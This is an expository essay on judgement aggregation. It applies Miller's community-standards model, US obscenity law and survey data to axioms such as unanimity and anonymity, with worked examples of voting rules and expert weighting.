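# Axioms for combining many people's judgements into one standard of acceptable conduct

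## The problem: many judgements, one standard

Judgement aggregation is the study of procedures that turn many people's judgements into a single judgement for the group. It lies between economics, law and philosophy, and borrows much of its method from voting theory. One of its problems arises when people disagree about which acts are acceptable, but an institution has to apply one standard of conduct to all of them. The institution may be a court deciding whether a defendant violated a community's norms, or a company training an AI system on ratings from many people.

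United States obscenity law shows the problem. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, so a state may punish people who distribute it, and someone has to decide which material is obscene. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), which Teaching American History's introduction to the decision still lists as a controlling precedent. The defendant had sent out unsolicited advertisements for sexually explicit books and a film, and a restaurant manager who received some of them complained to the police. Under the Court's three-part test, a jury asks whether "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex, whether it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.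 The jury may apply its own community's standard to the first two questions.

The justices regarded prurient appeal and patent offensiveness as questions of fact, and thought the nation too big and too diverse for one answer. But a state or a city is diverse too. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the community includes all its adults, sensitive and insensitive, but not children. Each juror must put personal opinion aside and determine "the collective view of the community, as best as it can be done", which presupposes that the adults have a collective view.

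People do not share one standard on sexual material. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 US adults in which 52% called viewing pornography morally wrong, 32% called it not a moral issue and 15% called it morally acceptable. Among those who called it wrong were 65% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats, and 67% of people aged 65 and over and 45% of those under 30. So did 80% of White evangelical Protestants and 28% of people without a religious affiliation. The survey asked about pornography in general, not about any particular film, so its figures could not decide a case. Opinions also change. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours in its annual poll fell by six to nine percentage points in the year to May 2026.

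The phrase "average person" does not remove the difficulty, because "obscene" and "not obscene" have no midpoint and people's objections do not line up from lax to strict. In *Pinkus* the justices worried that a jury would arrive at "a much lower 'average'" if it counted children, which makes sense if each person's tolerance is a number on a scale. But Evans and Corichi found that Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to condemn pornography, abortion and homosexuality, while Democrats were much more likely to condemn the death penalty, spanking children and being extremely rich, so neither group is simply more tolerant.

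Other parts of the law also refer to what a community thinks. Alan Miller, a legal scholar who is not the Miller of the court case, has worked on several of them. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2025) notes that courts judge negligence by the conduct of a reasonable person, although lawyers dispute whether this standard reflects what people actually think or an ideal. Courts judge good faith in contract by "community standards of decency, fairness, or reasonableness". A defamation plaintiff must show that a statement harmed their reputation in the community. *Collective Standards* (Miller 2019) adds international law and treats all of these as one problem.

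### A model of community standards

The problem took a precise form in Miller (2013), in *Community Standards*. The community is a set of n people, N = {1, …, n}. There is a finite set W of acts. Miller, with obscenity in mind, calls them works, and W then contains every work that anyone has created or could create. Each person i has a standard Sᵢ, which is a subset of W: the acts that i forbids. Person i permits everything outside Sᵢ. A profile is the list of everyone's standards, S = (S₁, …, Sₙ). An aggregation rule is a function f that takes any profile and returns one standard, f(S), for the community. (Miller's full model lets people judge several issues at once, such as prurient appeal and patent offensiveness, with one subset of W for each. A single issue is enough to state the problem.)

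The model has one restriction. No person may forbid everything, and neither may the community:

Sᵢ ≠ W for every person i, and f(S) ≠ W for every profile S.

Miller justifies this restriction by arguing that anyone who denied that somebody could create a work that is not obscene would be unreasonable as a matter of law. The later paper gives a more practical reason, using the example of defamation, which is that a society cannot function if every statement counts as defamatory. The model has no matching restriction against permitting everything because, as Miller remarks, nobody has to be offended by anything. The restriction seems harmless for individuals, since hardly anyone objects to every possible act, but it is demanding for the rule, which has to leave at least one act permitted whatever the profile, even when each person permits a different act.

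The model deliberately omits much else. W has no internal order, so the model does not record that one act is a worse version of another. A standard does not record how strongly a person objects, or why. Miller assumes that people reach their standards after reflection and with good information, which a telephone poll cannot guarantee. The rule also ignores what people believe about one another's views, except where those beliefs have shaped their own standards. Jurors under the *Pinkus* instruction are therefore in an unusual position, because they must estimate f(S) rather than contribute an Sᵢ, and the justices did not tell them what f is.

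### Judgements and preferences

The entries in a profile are judgements, meaning beliefs that an act is acceptable or unacceptable. A preference is a wish, for instance that the law allow or ban the act. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, separated "preference aggregation" from "judgment aggregation" in their analysis of courts with several judges. Miller adopts this distinction, so a standard contains a person's beliefs about which actions are acceptable, not their preferences over policy.

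People's preferences can differ from their judgements about what is acceptable. Suppose a town is deciding whether to license a casino. One resident thinks gambling is wrong but wants the licence granted because the casino would employ his daughter. His neighbour sees nothing wrong with gambling but wants the licence refused because her husband cannot stop once he starts. An official who collects preferences records him in favour and her against. An official who collects judgements records that he forbids gambling and she permits it. Both officials count one person on each side, but in a larger town their totals could differ, and a rule that is fair for one kind of input may be unsuitable for the other.

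Pollsters try to word their questions to separate moral judgements from opinions about the law. Gallup (2026) asks whether an act is morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether the respondent thinks it should be legal. Likewise, to "forbid" an act in Miller's model means to judge it unacceptable, which does not imply that the state should punish it.

Some theorists distinguish less sharply between preferences and judgements. In *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, Mongin (2012) treats a preference as one kind of judgement, and judgement aggregation as a generalisation of voting theory that admits every other kind. The casino example is compatible with this view. "A licence would be better for me than no licence" may well be a judgement, but it is a different judgement from "gambling is acceptable", and whoever applies a rule still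 has to decide which of them to collect. Distinguishing the two also does not guarantee honesty. Miller concedes that people sometimes misstate their judgements to influence the result, even where one might object to that on principle.

### Three people and four acts

A small example makes it possible to compare rules. The community consists of Ann, Ben and Cara, and W contains four acts from the Pew survey: having an extramarital affair (a), gambling (g), viewing pornography (p) and spanking a child (s). Their standards are:

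| | Affair (a) | Gambling (g) | Pornography (p) | Spanking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | forbids | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Ben | forbids | permits | forbids | permits |
| Cara | forbids | permits | permits | forbids |
| Number who forbid | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In symbols, the profile is ({a, g, p}, {a, p}, {a, s}). One standard is more permissive than another if everything it forbids is also forbidden by the other. Ben's is more permissive than Ann's, because he forbids two of the three acts she forbids and nothing else. Ben's and Cara's cannot be ranked this way, because he objects to pornography but not to spanking, and she does the reverse.

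Four simple procedures give four different answers:

| Procedure | The community forbids an act if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity-to-forbid | every person forbids it | {a} |
| Majority | more than half of the people forbid it | {a, p} |
| Dictatorship of Ann | Ann forbids it | {a, g, p} |
| Forbid what anyone forbids | at least one person forbids it | {a, g, p, s} |

Three of the four are quota rules, which forbid an act when at least a fixed number of people forbid it. With three people, the quota is three for unanimity-to-forbid, two for majority and one for forbidding what anyone forbids. Dictatorship is not a quota rule, because it depends on who forbids the act rather than how many people do.

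The last procedure breaks the restriction, because Ann, Ben and Cara each permit something but the community permits nothing. In Miller's model, an aggregation rule must return a standard other than W from every profile, so this procedure is not an aggregation rule.

Majority voting passes on this profile but fails on a similar one. Suppose Ben also condemns spanking and Cara also condemns gambling, so the profile becomes ({a, g, p}, {a, p, s}, {a, g, s}). Each person still satisfies the restriction, because Ann permits spanking, Ben permits gambling and Cara permits pornography. But at least two people now condemn each act, so the majority forbids all four.

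It is hard to imagine a real community in which every possible act has a majority against it. In the survey by Evans and Corichi, for example, 96% of adults found nothing morally wrong with eating meat. The model still rules out majority voting, because it requires a voting rule to give an answer for every profile, however unlikely. For any such result, it is fair to ask how much weight an improbable profile deserves. Unanimity-to-forbid never forbids everything, because the community permits whatever Ann permits, and Ann must permit something.

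### What an axiom does

The results {a}, {a, p} and {a, g, p} are all admissible standards, and examining them more closely will not show which procedure is fair. There are also too many possible rules to inspect one by one. Four acts have 16 subsets, and the restriction removes one, so each person has 15 possible standards. Three people then have 15³ = 3,375 possible profiles. A rule assigns one of the 15 standards to each profile, so there are 15³³⁷⁵ possible rules, a number with 3,970 digits.

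The axiomatic method sets conditions that a rule must meet, instead of inspecting rules one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with introducing this general approach to the study of preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet had investigated one method, majority voting, whereas Arrow took a whole class of methods and asked which of them satisfied certain axioms. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the same procedure for judgements, which is to define the rule as a mapping from profiles to collective judgements, impose axioms on it, and find out which combinations of axioms no rule can satisfy. An axiom in this sense is a requirement on how a rule behaves across all profiles, not a self-evident truth, and people can reject it if they find the reasons for it weak.

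Miller imposes four, each with a motive in law:

- Unanimity: if all individuals hold the same standard, that standard is the community's. (Miller's name for this is homogeneity.)
- Anonymity: if people exchange standards with one another, the community's standard stays the same.
- Neutrality between acts: if the acts trade labels in everyone's standard, they trade labels in the community's standard in the same way, and nothing else changes.
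- Responsiveness: if everyone's standard becomes more permissive or stays the same, the community's standard does not become stricter.

The unanimity axiom is easy to confuse with the unanimity-to-forbid rule, but the axiom applies only when people agree about every act in W, while the rule gives an answer for every profile. Majority voting and dictatorship also satisfy the axiom. If Ann, Ben and Cara all held the standard {a, p}, for example, every procedure in the table would return {a, p}.

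That profile also shows why one has to look at more than a single case. A dictatorship and a vote can't be told apart when everyone in the community agrees. But if Ann and Cara exchange standards, the profile becomes ({a, s}, {a, p}, {a, g, p}). The community contains the same three opinions as before, but the dictatorship of Ann now returns {a, s} instead of {a, g, p}, which violates anonymity. One such pair of profiles is enough to show that a rule violates an axiom, but proving that a rule satisfies one requires an argument that covers all 3,375 profiles.

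Of the four procedures in the table, only unanimity-to-forbid satisfies every axiom and returns an admissible standard from every profile. Miller proved that almost no other procedure satisfies the four axioms. Someone who thinks that Ann, Ben and Cara's community should forbid more than affairs therefore has to give up one of the axioms or change the model.

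## Unanimity: keeping what everyone agrees on

The unanimity axiom covers the easiest case, in which everyone holds the same standard. It requires that if S₁ = S₂ = … = Sₙ, then f(S) = S₁. Only 15 of the 3,375 possible profiles for Ann, Ben and Cara give all three the same standard.

Miller argues that if everyone holds the same standard and the community's standard is different, the community's standard must come from something other than the people's. Only the unanimity axiom excludes the rule that forbids nothing, whatever anyone thinks. This rule satisfies the other three axioms because it treats people alike and acts alike, and never becomes stricter when people become more tolerant. But if Ann, Ben and Cara all condemned affairs, an official who applied it would announce that their community had no objection to affairs.

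### Agreement about a single act

In the original example the three standards differ, so the axiom does not apply. But Ann, Ben and Cara all condemn affairs, and it would be hard to explain to them why their community permits affairs. Act-by-act unanimity covers this case by requiring the community to forbid any act that every person forbids and to permit any act that every person permits. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) define unanimity this way in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, for propositions instead of acts, and note that it is stronger than the version about identical sets of judgements.

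A rule can satisfy the weaker version and violate the stronger one. For example, a rule might return the common standard when everyone agrees completely and forbid nothing otherwise. This rule satisfies the weaker version, but it permits affairs in the original example.

Some rules in the research literature have the same defect. One of them chooses the collective judgement that minimises the largest number of disagreements with any one person. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) gives a counterexample, adapted here to conduct. Two people judge four acts, and also the claim that all four deserve the same verdict. One person condemns all four, the other permits all four, and both accept the claim. If the rule sides with either person, it disagrees with the other about four acts. If it condemns two acts and permits two, it has only three disagreements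 with each person, two about acts and one about the claim. The rule therefore selects a split and rejects a claim that both people accept. Some reward models, the scoring functions that AI developers train on human comparisons, also fail to preserve unanimous comparisons.

Under responsiveness, the two versions no longer differ. For any profile S, let I be the set of acts that everyone forbids, which is the intersection of the individual standards. We can compare S with a profile in which every person holds the standard I.

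1. Each person permits something, so I is not the whole of W and is an admissible standard. By the unanimity axiom, f(I, …, I) = I.
2. Everyone is at least as permissive in the new profile as in S, because I is contained in every Sᵢ.
3. By responsiveness, f(I, …, I) is contained in f(S). So the community forbids everything in I.

The argument for permitted acts uses the union U, the set of acts that at least one person forbids. If U = W, there is no act that everyone permits, and nothing to prove. Otherwise f(U, …, U) = U by the unanimity axiom. Every Sᵢ is contained in U, so responsiveness implies that f(S) is contained in U, and the community permits whatever everyone permits. Together:

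S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ⊆ f(S) ⊆ S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ.

Miller uses the intersection argument as the first step in the proof of his main theorem. The converse holds because the intersection and the union are the same set when all the standards are identical. The two versions are therefore equivalent for a responsive rule. Endriss and colleagues point out that independence also makes them equivalent, because if the verdict on an act depends only on judgements about that act, agreement about other acts cannot affect it.

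These bounds can leave many issues undecided. Suppose Cara drops her objection to spanking, so that the profile is ({a, g, p}, {a, p}, {a}). Any rule that satisfies both axioms must forbid affairs and permit spanking, but it may forbid or permit gambling and pornography. Unanimity-to-forbid always returns the lower bound. Miller's *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards* calls it the "union rule" because it counts conduct as reasonable if anyone considers it reasonable. The paper describes the rule as the most inclusive view of reasonableness that satisfies a basic Pareto criterion.

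A large population hardly ever agrees completely, but extending act-by-act unanimity to near-unanimity can forbid every act. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults must forbid any act that 999 of them condemn. If each adult permits only acts that nobody else permits, then at least 999 adults condemn each act, and the town must forbid everything, which Miller's model does not allow. A similar problem arises with preferences. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) proves that even minimal extensions of the Pareto principle to almost unanimous judgements conflict with a basic requirement of consistency.

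Economists usually state unanimity as the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers x to y, society should prefer x to y. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2016) distinguishes a weak version, which covers only unanimous strict preferences, from a strong one. The strong version also makes society indifferent when everyone is indifferent, and makes it prefer x when at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. Both versions apply to each pair of options separately, so they demand more than a rule that adopts a ranking only when everyone shares all of it. They also use people's preferences, whereas act-by-act unanimity uses their judgements about whether acts are acceptable. Suppose everyone in a town thinks gambling is wrong but wants a casino for the jobs. The Pareto principle then favours the casino, which can be correct even though act-by-act unanimity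 also correctly makes gambling unacceptable by the town's standard.

### The same verdict for opposite reasons

Mongin thinks the Pareto principle is too broad, because it applies even when people share a preference for different reasons, which he calls "spurious unanimity". In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The other group expects only a little extra convenience, and wants the bridge because it will leave intact a way of life they value.

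The same thing can happen with verdicts on conduct. Suppose Dan and Eve both judge spanking by its likely effect on a child's character, and give not spanking a score of 0. Dan thinks spanking usually makes children obedient, and he dislikes obedience. Eve values obedience but thinks spanking usually makes children defiant.

| | Chance that spanking makes a child obedient | Value of an obedient child | Value of a defiant child | Expected value of spanking |
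|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.8 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 |
| Eve | 0.2 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 |

Dan and Eve condemn spanking equally. But if they agreed on a probability p, Dan's expected value would be 1 − 2p and Eve's would be 2p − 1. Whenever one is negative the other is positive, so no shared belief could lead both to condemn it. They agree only because their beliefs about children differ, which means at least one of them is wrong about children.

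Mongin argues that an observer needs a reason to endorse a preference, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer has to rely on the individuals' reasons, which conflict in a case like this. Their agreement therefore doesn't determine what the observer should prefer, though it doesn't follow that the observer should adopt the opposite preference.

This exposes an assumption in Miller's defence of the axiom. Miller argues that a rule which breaks unanimity must draw on something other than individual standards. That is true, but the rule could draw on people's own reasons for their standards. A rule that permitted spanking after examining Dan's and Eve's reasons would still rely entirely on what they think.

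Criteria for unanimity differ in how much agreement on reasons they require. Two people may condemn affairs for different but compatible reasons, one because affairs break promises and the other because they hurt children. Mongin denies that agreement has any normative standing without shared reasons. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require only that there be some single belief under which everyone would still have the preference, even if nobody holds that belief. In one of their examples, an inventor gives her company a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%, but the investment suits both of them at either figure, so their disagreement does no harm. Dan and Eve fail both this test and Mongin's.

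People can even agree spuriously on a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both camps therefore support a two-thirds rule, but at least one of them is mistaken about how many voters it has.

Agreement of this kind may also be a reason for caution. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes experts who all give an option the same value, although some are certain that one event will happen and others are certain that a different one will. A decision maker who notices the conflict may reasonably trust none of them and choose something safer.

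### When everyone is wrong

People can also agree on both a verdict and the reasons for it, and all be wrong. If a whole town believes that a harmless food is poisonous, it will condemn anyone who serves it to guests. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler remark that once we admit each person's beliefs may be wrong, it is hard to rule out that everyone's are.

An example from Mongin shows that this can happen without faulty reasoning. Suppose an urn contains one white ball for every nine black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Each is then asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball should answer "odd", because the other ball is probably black, and someone who drew a black ball should answer "even" for the same reason. If both answer "odd", an observer who hears them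 can infer that both balls were white and that the total is therefore even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adopts the term "complementary ignorance" for agreement that arises only because people have different private information. Such agreement can also arise about conduct. Suppose a factory's practice is dangerous only if two safeguards both fail. One resident knows that the first has failed, another knows that the second has, and each assumes that the other one works. Both judge the practice acceptable, so act-by-act unanimity requires the community to permit it, even though both residents would condemn it if they shared what they know.

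Shared prejudice is harder to correct because it may not rest on a false belief. The axiom offers some protection, since "everyone" includes the people whom the prejudice harms, and one dissenter prevents unanimity. That protection fails if those people have come to share the prejudice or do not belong to the community. For example, a town may unanimously condemn a religious practice because nobody who follows that religion lives there.

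One remedy is a list of protected acts that no community may forbid, however many people object. A rule with such a list deliberately breaks the unanimity axiom. As Miller's argument predicts, it draws on something other than the residents' views, which is an advantage here. The axiom is appropriate for finding out what a community condemns, but there may be good grounds to override it when deciding what to punish. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, go further for negligence law and reject any definition of reasonableness based on observed practice or perception.

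### Combining reasons, or improving the verdicts

One response to spurious unanimity is to aggregate beliefs and values separately, then derive the verdict from the results. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with a duel. Each gentleman assigns 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, and is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, his expected value is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning, and averaging their values makes either man's death worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the duel is worse than no duel. Averaging therefore reverses a unanimous preference, but the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, whom they cite for a similar case, thought it was the correct procedure.

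Their own proposal restricts the Pareto condition to options whose outcome probabilities everyone accepts. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of their values. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), a planner who applies the Pareto principle without restriction has to ignore some individuals unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible.

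Averaging does not help with the urn, however. Both people put the chance of an even total at 10%, so any weighted average of their beliefs is also 10%, although the observer can be certain the total is even. Combining reasons also requires information that a profile of standards does not contain, and it suits verdicts based on predictions better than a verdict such as "an affair breaks a promise". If a group votes on the premises of an argument, the result can also contradict a conclusion that every member shares.

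Another reply is Miller's assumption that standards are informed and reflective. It handles the case of Dan and Eve, because they would no longer agree if evidence brought them to the same probability. At p = 0.7, for instance, Dan would still condemn spanking but Eve would approve of it. The assumption can also handle the urn case if people share what they know. Mongin notes that if each person hears the other's answer, both will realise there were two white balls and change their minds.

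Even people with good information may not be able to settle on one probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for a future event. A reform would give the first politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it does not, and the second the reverse, while the status quo gives each of them 0. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good across the whole range, because the reform has an expected value of +10 for the first politician at 80% and for the second at 20%. They agree on this even though they have opposite interests, they rely on opposite ends of the range, and the average of their two payoffs from the reform is −20 whether or not the event happens. Kurata and Nakamura respond by respecting such agreement only where people's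 tastes do not conflict.

Mongin also argues that unanimity can be spurious even without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists only the second. Each group dislikes the other effect but thinks the gain outweighs the loss, so both support the bridge. Mongin denies that their agreement should bind an observer. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, by contrast, accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain. Their position seems stronger for community standards, because if everyone still condemns an act after learning all the facts, an official who permits it cannot point to any mistake they have made.

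The assumption of informed judgement therefore answers the objection from factual error better than the objection from prejudice, since prejudice may survive any amount of information. The assumption is also difficult to apply in practice. An official who sets aside a unanimous verdict because people have not reflected enough needs a test of reflection that does not depend on the verdict, or else the official's standard replaces theirs.

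## Anonymity: counting every person equally

Under anonymity, the community's standard depends on which standards people hold, not on who holds them. Let π be a permutation of N, which hands out the existing standards to the same n people in a new order, and let πS be the resulting profile. An aggregation rule is anonymous if

f(πS) = f(S) for every profile S and every permutation π.

An anonymous rule can use only the number of people who hold each standard. If we ignore who holds which standard, the 3,375 possible profiles for Ann, Ben and Cara reduce to 680, so the designer of an anonymous rule has only 680 answers to choose.

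Anonymity excludes dictatorship, as swapping Ann's and Cara's standards showed earlier, but also many rules that have no dictator. Suppose Ann has two votes, Ben and Cara have one each, and the community forbids an act if at least three of the four votes condemn it. The table compares the original profile with the one where Ann and Cara swap standards.

| | Votes to forbid, original profile | Votes to forbid, after the exchange |
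|---|---|---|
| Affair (a) | 4 | 4 |
| Gambling (g) | 2 | 1 |
| Pornography (p) | 3 | 2 |
| Spanking (s) | 1 | 2 |
| Result | {a, p} | {a} |

The exchange changes the result, so the rule is not anonymous. But nobody is a dictator, since none of the three people holds the standard {a} after the exchange. The rule also satisfies the other three axioms, and it never forbids everything, because an act that Ann permits gets at most two votes. With three people, it is the same as the "president-majority rule", under which a work is permitted if either a majority or the President of the United States permits it. Miller's *The Problem of Obscenity* gives that rule as an example of a breach of anonymity. If Miller had required only that there be no dictator, the rule would have passed, and the community could have forbidden more than affairs.

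Anonymity forbids giving a judgement more or less weight because of who holds it, but allows weights that depend on the judgement itself. For example, a rule could ignore anyone who condemns more than two of the four acts and take a majority of the others. In the original profile, this rule ignores Ann, so the community forbids only affairs, the one act that both Ben and Cara condemn. If Ann stopped condemning gambling, her vote would count again, and the community would also forbid pornography by two votes to one. The rule violates responsiveness, because the community becomes stricter when Ann becomes more tolerant. It still satisfies anonymity, because it would ignore anyone who held Ann's original standard.

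### The legal grounds

Miller gives two reasons for the axiom. The law generally requires equal treatment of individuals, and the Supreme Court has held that the views of all adults in the community must be taken into account.

The second reason goes back to *Roth v. United States* (1957), in which the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a New York bookseller convicted of mailing obscene material. An older English test allowed courts to condemn a book for the effect of isolated passages on the most susceptible readers. The Court rejected that test and approved a jury instruction to consider the whole community, "young and old, educated and uneducated, the religious and the irreligious". In *Pinkus*, the Court counted sensitive adults as part of the community but said it would be a mistake to focus on them.

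Both rulings concern whose views a jury considers. Anonymity requires more, since giving Ann an extra vote violates it even though Ben and Cara still have a say. *Pinkus* also holds only that, in the "narrow and limited context" of the case, a jury "can consider them all". At the trial, the prosecutor came closer to equal counting when he told the jurors to "add them all up" and come up with a middle range, according to the transcript of the oral argument at the U.S. Supreme Court. The argument for counting everyone equally, and not just including everyone, therefore rests mainly on Miller's other reason, equal treatment.

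In another respect, the justices asked for more than anonymity. The *Pinkus* opinion repeats an earlier statement that jurors should apply the standard of the average person, not of the most prudish or the most tolerant. An anonymous rule can still let one such person decide. If an act is forbidden whenever anyone would forbid it, one prudish person is enough to forbid it, and under unanimity-to-forbid, where everyone must agree to forbid an act, one tolerant person is enough to permit it.

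### Who is in the population

Anonymity requires a rule to count every member of the community equally, but it doesn't determine who is a member. Miller points out that an official can exclude people's opinions by defining those people as non-members. An official who can choose members by their opinions can get almost any result from an anonymous rule. The instruction in *Roth* included children in the community, but the justices excluded them 21 years later in *Pinkus*. The English judge Patrick Devlin, who defended laws against immoral behaviour, thought the community consisted only of reasonable persons. Miller replies that this may be circular if whether someone is reasonable depends on what they believe.

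The result also depends on where the community's boundary is drawn. The law blog The Laboratorium (2024) calls the test in *Roth* "profoundly ambiguous" about whether the community was local or national. *Miller v. California* allowed local standards, so Maine or Mississippi need not accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerates. Suppose 70 of the 100 adults in one town condemn gambling, and 90 of the 300 adults in the next town do. Those who condemn it are a majority in the first town but a minority, 160 of 400, in the two towns combined. Both counts give equal weight to every adult they include. The internet has made it harder to choose a boundary, since a website has readers in every town. Albert, in *Imagine a Community*, describes how online networks sharpened the dispute over whose standards matter, and argues that payment companies' rules have since displaced the legal ones.

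Even when the population is fixed, giving every survey respondent equal weight may not count every member of the population equally. Suppose half of a town's adults are under 50, but only 25 of the 100 people who answer a survey are. Of the 75 older respondents, 48 condemn pornography, and of the 25 younger ones, 5 do. A simple count gives 53% against. If the pollster gives each younger respondent a weight of 2 and each older one a weight of ⅔, to match the town's population, the figure falls to 42%. These unequal weights make the survey represent the town's adults more equally. A developer who surveys the public about an AI system's rules must also decide whether to weight the responses.

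Courts usually don't survey residents, and Miller notes that they have not generally required evidence of local standards. Jurors therefore have to guess what residents think and combine those views on their own. An anonymous rule does little to help people whose views the jurors guess wrongly.

### When some people judge better

Condorcet's theorem supports equal weights on grounds of accuracy rather than fairness. If a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and each person independently finds it with the same probability above one half, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. In *Challenging the Majority Rule*, Lahno credits the rediscovery of this theorem with making majority rule a standard reference point in debates about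 how to combine independent opinions.

If some people are more accurate than others, however, equal weights are usually not best. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived the best rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman published the same result two years later. Assume that both answers are equally likely beforehand, both kinds of error are equally bad, and people judge independently. Let A be the people who answer yes and B the people who answer no.

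1. If yes is correct, the probability of this split is the product of p over everyone in A times the product of 1 − p over everyone in B. If no is correct, p and 1 − p change places.
2. Yes is therefore at least as likely as no when the product of the odds p/(1 − p) over A is at least as large as the product over B.
3. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each person should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)).

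In *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, Berend and Sapir state the rule as a comparison of two sums. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, which makes their opinion count as evidence for the opposite answer.

Suppose three doctors have to decide whether a patient needs an operation. The senior doctor has an accuracy of 0.9 and the two junior doctors 0.6 each. A simple majority is right in these cases:

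| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 |
| The senior doctor and one junior | 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432 |
| Only the two juniors | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| Total | 0.792 |

The best weights are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the senior doctor and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for each junior. The two juniors together have only 0.81, so the best rule in this example is a dictatorship in which the senior doctor always prevails. The group is then right with probability 0.9. Six junior doctors would all have to agree to outweigh the senior one. If the senior doctor's accuracy were below about 0.69, the simple majority would be best. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* sets out more generally when to use a simple majority, a single expert or something in between.

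Choosing these weights requires knowing each doctor's accuracy. Suppose the hospital knows that one of the three doctors has an accuracy of 0.9 but not which one. If it follows a doctor chosen at random, it will be right with probability 0.7, which is worse than the majority's 0.792. To do better than the majority, it has to pick the most accurate doctor more than 64% of the time. Equal weights are therefore sensible when nobody can reliably identify the expert.

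A hospital can check its doctors' records against what happened to their patients, but nobody has a comparable record for judgements about whether gambling is acceptable. Anyone compiling one would first need a list of correct answers, which would be their own standard. Measuring how often each person agrees with the others would make anyone in a permanent minority look incompetent. Some indirect signs of good judgement, such as knowing the relevant facts or having no personal stake, can be assessed without a list of correct answers. They may be reasons to trust one person more than another, but they don't yield a number to put into the formula.

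The argument also works only if a correct answer exists. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) explicitly assume this when they analyse accuracy, supposing an independent fact of the matter such as the weight of an ox. Philosophers have long disputed whether moral questions have answers of this kind. Miller's model treats standards as subjective, so there is nothing for p to measure. A moral realist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks, could reply that people who condemned slavery when their neighbours accepted it were better judges than their neighbours. That is hard to deny, but it is a reason to trust their view of what is wrong. A court that applies community standards asks what the community considers wrong, and on that question each resident is the best authority on their own standard.

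Jurors' estimates of the community's view, by contrast, can be more or less accurate. A court could in principle give more weight to jurors who know the community well while still counting every resident's standard equally.

Where there is a correct answer, weighting everyone equally reduces accuracy less in a large group than in a small one. Dietrich and List report that the majority's accuracy still approaches certainty as the group grows, even if people differ in ability, provided that they are independent and competent on average. They regard the assumptions behind such theorems as very unrealistic. Independence seems especially doubtful for moral judgements, since people in one community learn them from the same families, schools and churches. If most of them share a mistake, a majority vote will not correct it, however many people vote.

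Miller accepts that anonymity can be undesirable when people differ in expertise. A panel that includes a graduate student and a Nobel laureate might not treat them alike, and a "reasonable doctor" standard relies on doctors' expertise. A court can apply such a standard and keep anonymity by defining the community as the medical profession and counting each doctor equally. Patients then have no say, which is easier to defend for some questions than for others. Doctors know better than patients how likely a complication is, but not how much it would matter to the patient. In *Montgomery* (2015), a case about a risk in childbirth, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it.

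### Minorities that always lose

Suppose 900 residents of a town keep Sunday as their holy day and condemn shops that open on it, while the other 100 keep Saturday and condemn shops that open then. Under majority rule, the town forbids Sunday opening and permits Saturday opening. The rule is anonymous because if two residents exchanged standards, there would still be 900 of one kind and 100 of the other, so the outcome would be the same. Although each member of the minority has an equal vote, the minority loses on every question that divides the two groups.

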